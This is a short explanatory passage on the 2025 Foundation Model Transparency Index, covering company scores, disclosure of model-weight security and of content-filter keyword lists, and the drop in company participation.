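In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year, though the researchers had also made the test harder.

DeepSeek scored 75% for model behavior even though its keyword library is secret, so readers can learn little about political blocks from these scores. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think this reduces security little, if at all. That is some evidence against the claim that openness about safeguards must weaken them. Publishing a list of blocked words is riskier than describing how weights are protected, but the same reasoning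 supports disclosing what a filter covers and how strict it is.

Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Apple and Microsoft declined to submit a report, and Stability AI did not respond. The index therefore has no 2025 scores for the companies behind the iPhone keyboard, GitHub Copilot and Stable Diffusion, whose hidden lists outsiders had to recover.
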